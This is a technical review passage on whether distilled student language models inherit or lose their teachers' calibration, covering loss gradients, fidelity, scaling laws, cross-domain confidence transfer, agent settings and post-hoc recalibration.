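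Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, identified a way in which the usual loss may preserve overconfidence. Many implementations save computation by comparing teacher and student only on the token the student actually wrote. Write $p$ for the student's probability of that token and $q$ for the teacher's. The gradients for its score are

$$\text{usual: } (1-p)\log\frac{p}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{Bernoulli: } p - q$$

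If the student gives a token a probability of $p = 0.98$ and the teacher gives it 0.70, the usual loss produces a gradient of only 0.007, because the factor $1-p$ makes the correction very small. The Bernoulli loss treats the token as a yes-or-no prediction and produces a gradient of 0.28, the same as an ordinary soft label. In the main experiment, the student gave about 72% of its tokens a probability above 0.9. These tokens contributed 2.4% of the total gradient under the usual loss and 46.5% under the Bernoulli loss.

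The new loss raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 44.4% to 51.8% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. With three other teacher–student pairs, the gains were between 1 and 2 points. The student also assigned probabilities above 0.9 to fewer tokens, as expected from the gradient.

Cao and colleagues also report a lower ECE on 500 mathematics problems, but they show the size of the improvement only in a chart. They sampled eight solutions to each problem and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the student's confidence. ECE measured this way can improve even if the student still writes "Confidence: 1.0" after every answer. The method also requires eight samples per question when the student is in use, whereas CaOPD needs repeated sampling only during training.

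## Do the gains survive a change of task, domain or model size?

A student's confidence can stop matching its accuracy for at least three reasons. The student may fail to match its teacher even on the training examples, or it may match the teacher there but not on new data. It may also match the teacher's confidence everywhere but give more wrong answers than the teacher does.

Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. A student that gives the same confidence but gets only 70 right has an overconfidence gap and an ECE of 0.20. Its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for an equally accurate student with a confidence of 0.7. This can happen because a student can learn how sure to be about a kind of question without learning which answer is right. A student that copied the teacher's probabilities exactly would avoid this, because it would also give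 the teacher's answers. But even that student would become overconfident on a new task if the teacher's accuracy fell there and its confidence didn't.

### Can a student match its teacher?

Fidelity is how closely a student matches its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it mainly by agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher have the same top answer. In two of their experiments, the student had the same design as its teacher, so it can't have been too small to match it. On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer network agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80%, even when the researchers added synthetic training images.

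Part of the problem was that the student didn't match the teacher on its own training images. Agreement on the training set was 95% with 50,000 synthetic images added, but only 60% with heavily altered images (rotated, flipped and recoloured). In a simpler test with a 20-layer network, extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes raised this agreement only from 79% to 83%.

The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. With 25% teacher weights or less, training settled on a worse solution. More varied training images often improved agreement on new images, but they also made the teacher harder to match on the training images.

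Matching the teacher closely mattered more for calibration than for accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble (several networks with averaged predictions), the student that matched it most closely was always the best calibrated, but not always the most accurate. In one experiment, the researchers trained the teacher on half of CIFAR-100. Compared with students distilled on that same half, students distilled on the other half matched the teacher more closely and had a lower ECE, but were less accurate.

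A student can agree closely with its teacher without having learned from it. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues found that a teacher's own students often agreed with it only slightly more than students of a different teacher did.

Later work on language models also found that a student's accuracy and its fidelity to the teacher can diverge. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) examined distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students. On most tests, how often a student agreed with its teacher had little correlation with how well it performed. On two of six mathematics tests the correlation was clearly negative, reaching −0.63 on one. The correlations appear to pool students of different sizes, which makes them hard to interpret, and the study didn't measure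 calibration.

### Small students and larger teachers

The accuracy gains are smaller for larger students. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, distillation improved mathematical reasoning over ordinary fine-tuning by 10.4% for a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters, 5.4% for one with 3 billion and 0.2% for one with 7 billion. The largest teacher wasn't always the best, as the 1.5-billion-parameter student did better with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 14-billion-parameter one.

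Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, also found that in pretraining, better teachers eventually produced worse students. A student with 198 million parameters predicted text better after distillation from any teacher they tried than after ordinary training. For a student with 1.82 billion parameters, only the teachers trained with the most computation gave an advantage. With enough data or computation, distillation never beat ordinary training.

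An appendix to the paper examines calibration, always with the 198-million-parameter student. Confidence here is the probability of the most likely next token. The teachers were very well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.004 to 0.006. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution over tokens and others from its top choice alone. Busbridge and colleagues compared the students' confidence with three standards:

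| Standard | Trained on full distribution | Trained on top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Actual next token in the data | Well calibrated | Overconfident, but less so with larger teachers |
| Teacher's top choice | Underconfident | Calibrated |
| Teacher's confidence | Close when the student is confident; too low when it is unsure and the teacher is large | Overconfident with small teachers; underconfident in low-confidence groups with large ones |

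The first row covers ordinary calibration, where training on the teacher's full distributions works better than training on its top choices. Top choices hide the teacher's uncertainty, just as greedy text does. A student trained on them learns only how often the teacher ranks a token first, so its confidence is calibrated to how often it matches the teacher's top choice. If a student instead copies the teacher's probability of 0.6 for its top token, it matches that choice every time, so its confidence looks too low when measured against the teacher's top choices.

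For the last row, the researchers grouped predictions by the student's confidence and replaced accuracy in the ECE formula with the teacher's mean confidence:

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_{\text{teacher}}(B_m)-\text{conf}_{\text{student}}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With larger teachers, students trained on the teacher's top choices went from overconfident to underconfident in the groups where they were least sure, and became less overconfident in the groups where they were most sure. The researchers suggest that a small student has trouble learning rare events.

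But a student can be underconfident by this measure and still be calibrated against the data. Suppose a large teacher uses a clue that the student doesn't, and on some group of examples the teacher's mean confidence is 0.4 and it is right 40% of the time. If the student's mean confidence is 0.3 and it is right 30% of the time, both models are calibrated. Raising the student's confidence to match the teacher's would make the student overconfident.

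Increasing the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion lowered ECE against the data for students trained on full distributions and raised it for students trained on top choices, which widened the gap between them. A developer who has only a teacher's most probable text therefore can't expect to fix overconfidence by training on more of it. These results cover single tokens in ordinary web text, and they don't show whether the students were calibrated about whole answers or whether larger students would behave the same way.

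### Does learned confidence carry over to another domain?

A teacher that is unfamiliar with a domain can make its students perform much worse. When Ramesh and colleagues used teachers without fine-tuning them for the tasks, students' performance fell by up to 40%. Evidence is mixed on whether gains in calibration carry over to new domains and tasks. Students of the temperature-corrected teachers in *FIRST* kept a lower ECE on two unseen datasets, but confidence trained with CaOPD carried over only partly from one task to another.

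Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested transfer between domains more systematically, but with an unusual teacher and student. Both are small predictors that read the activations of the same language model at different times:

1. The model reads a question and a request to estimate its chance of answering correctly. Kale records its activations.
2. The model answers, then reads a request to estimate whether that answer is right. Kale records its activations again.
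3. The teacher, a probe, learns to predict from the second set of activations whether the answer is right.
4. The student learns to predict the teacher's estimate from the first set of activations.

The student can therefore estimate confidence before the model has written anything. Software could use the estimate to send a hard question to a search tool or a larger model. Estimating confidence after the model answers takes more than twice as much compute.

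Kale used five open-weight models and nine datasets in three domains. The table compares the distilled student with a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers from the same early activations. The figures are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Domain | Early probe, no distillation | Distilled student | Teacher, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
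| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Distillation closed between half and three-quarters of the gap to the teacher. It also reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on factual recall from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the teacher. Distillation probably helped because the teacher's estimates are soft labels, which are less noisy than a single right or wrong outcome.

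Kale also reports that students trained on 25 examples beat early probes trained on the same number. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the teacher had learned from the full training set, so the students had indirect help from many more labelled answers.

With 500 training examples, distillation also lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on unseen datasets in the same domain, by 0.025 to 0.042 for all five models. With 25 examples, it raised ECE for two of the five. Distillation brought no consistent gain between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. Of the seven training-set sizes Kale tried, it lowered the average ECE at three and raised it at four.

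Both methods were poorly calibrated between domains, with ECEs of roughly 0.55 to 0.63. Kale had balanced the data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the examples, so a predictor that always gave 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15. That is lower than both methods' ECEs between domains, and lower than the distilled students' ECEs of 0.25 to 0.31 on unseen datasets within a domain, although such a predictor couldn't rank answers.

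### Why an agent's own steps matter

Unfamiliar situations can also arise within a single task. When a student model acts as an agent on a task with many steps, its mistakes add up and lead to situations its teacher rarely encountered.

Suppose a teacher makes a mistake on 1% of steps and its student on 3%, independently at each step. The teacher will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, and the student 54%. The student therefore has to recover from mistakes much more often, but the teacher's data contain few examples of how to do so.

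*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defines a measure of what this does to confidence, the calibration-transfer gap. It starts with an estimator $\hat R$ that reads the history of a task so far, $h_t$, and gives the chance of eventual success. The estimator is calibrated on the teacher's histories. The gap is its largest error on the student's histories:

$$\Delta = \sup_c \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}[\,Y \mid \hat R(h_t)=c\,] - c\,\bigr|$$

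$Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $c$ is a confidence level. If the estimator gives 0.9 for a set of histories from which the student succeeds only 70% of the time, the gap is at least 0.2. Unlike ECE, this measure depends only on the worst confidence level, even if that level is rare.

The gap can grow because the student reaches different situations from the teacher, and because it may be less capable than the teacher in the same situation. On-policy distillation addresses only the first cause. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) combines it with training on the teacher's text, which supplies better partial solutions. The method adjusts the strength of the training signal according to how valid each model's proposed next step is. "Calibrated" in the title refers to this adjustment, not to confidence.

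Neither approach guarantees that the student will be as capable as the teacher, so a student could practise in all the right situations and still need to be less confident in them than the teacher. The survey found no measurements of this gap.

### Distilling calibration as a separate goal

Most of these methods train a student to do a task and then measure its calibration. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), instead starts with an already trained small classifier and uses a larger one only to correct the small one's confidence. The thesis also shows a case in which ordinary distillation failed to pass on the large model's calibration.

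The correction requires unlabelled examples but no correct answers:

1. Both models classify the unlabelled examples, and a program measures how far apart their probability distributions are on each one.
2. The program chooses a distance that covers a required share of the examples. For 90% coverage with 1,000 examples, it takes the 901st smallest distance.
3. In use, the small model's output becomes the centre of a set containing every distribution within that distance.
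4. The program combines the set into a single distribution.

For the last step, let $L_y$ and $U_y$ be the lowest and highest probabilities that the set allows for class $y$. The final probability is the same fraction of the way between them for every class:

$$q(y) = L_y + b\,(U_y-L_y), \qquad b=\frac{1-\sum_y L_y}{\sum_y (U_y-L_y)}$$

Suppose a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.85, and the set allows 0.50 to 0.95 for airplane, 0.03 to 0.40 for automobile and 0.02 to 0.30 for bird. Then $b$ is 0.45/1.10, or 0.41, and the final probabilities are 0.68 for airplane, 0.18 for automobile and 0.13 for bird. Airplane is still the top answer, but its probability falls from 0.85 to 0.68.

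On three classes of CIFAR-10 images, the method lowered the small model's ECE by about 4%, and on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, by about 5%. These appear to be percentage points. Compared with the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that needs little compute, the reductions were 3% and 2%. With suitable settings, accuracy on the images didn't fall, but making the sets too large eventually worsened both calibration and accuracy. The experiments don't compare the method with temperature scaling of the small model, the obvious alternative when labelled examples are available.

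Huang proves that the set contains the large model's distribution at least as often as required. The proof assumes that the unlabelled examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. So the proof doesn't cover a change of domain, which Huang leaves to future work.

The guarantee also concerns only agreement with the large model, so if the large model is confidently wrong, the set can satisfy the guarantee by including that mistake. In the SNLI experiment, Huang had already corrected the large model's confidence with temperature scaling. The guarantee does not cover the single distribution that the program derives from the set.

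Huang notes that a small model may stay badly calibrated on inputs that are too hard for it, whatever the distillation method. The next chapter of the thesis addresses this by sending such inputs to the large model.

### Recalibrating the finished student

A developer with some labelled examples can correct the trained student's confidence directly, without using the teacher. In the opening example, the student gave a confidence of 0.9 but was right 70% of the time. The developer could measure this gap on held-out examples and replace 0.9 with 0.7. This removes the ECE of 0.20 whether the cause was the teacher, the loss or the student's lower accuracy.

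The correction needs enough held-out answers to estimate accuracy precisely. With only 50, the standard error of an observed accuracy of 70% is about 6 percentage points. Software must also apply the correction, because a student that has learned to write "Confidence: 0.9" will keep writing it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows the limits of recalibration in an experiment with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a distilled student for this purpose. The model answered 300 questions by searching for information, and after each step it stated its chance of reaching the right answer. The researchers then used isotonic regression to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success that never falls as confidence rises. They fitted the curve on some tasks and tested it on others.

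| Measure | Stated confidence | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps together | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| ECE at the worst step number | 0.289 | 0.260 |
| AUROC | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Brier score | 0.251 | 0.229 |

The average error fell by more than three-quarters, although the 95% interval for the new error was 0.017 to 0.133. The ranking of right and wrong outcomes didn't improve, because the curve raises or lowers confidence levels without reversing their order. The recalibrated confidence carried little information about individual tasks, since always stating the agent's overall success rate would also have given a Brier score of about 0.23.

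The worst step number barely improved because every step shared one curve. The same problem arises with domains. Suppose a student gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and is right on 85% of chemistry questions and 55% of history questions. If the held-out data contain equal numbers of each, recalibration replaces 0.9 with 0.7. The ECE over all the questions is then zero, but the student is underconfident by 0.15 in chemistry and overconfident by 0.15 in history. If users later ask four history questions for every chemistry question, overall accuracy falls to 61% and the student is overconfident overall again.

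Separate corrections for chemistry and history would fix this if the developer has labelled examples of both and the software can tell them apart. The corrections still wouldn't change the student's answers, so they would reduce false statements only if the software acts on low confidence.
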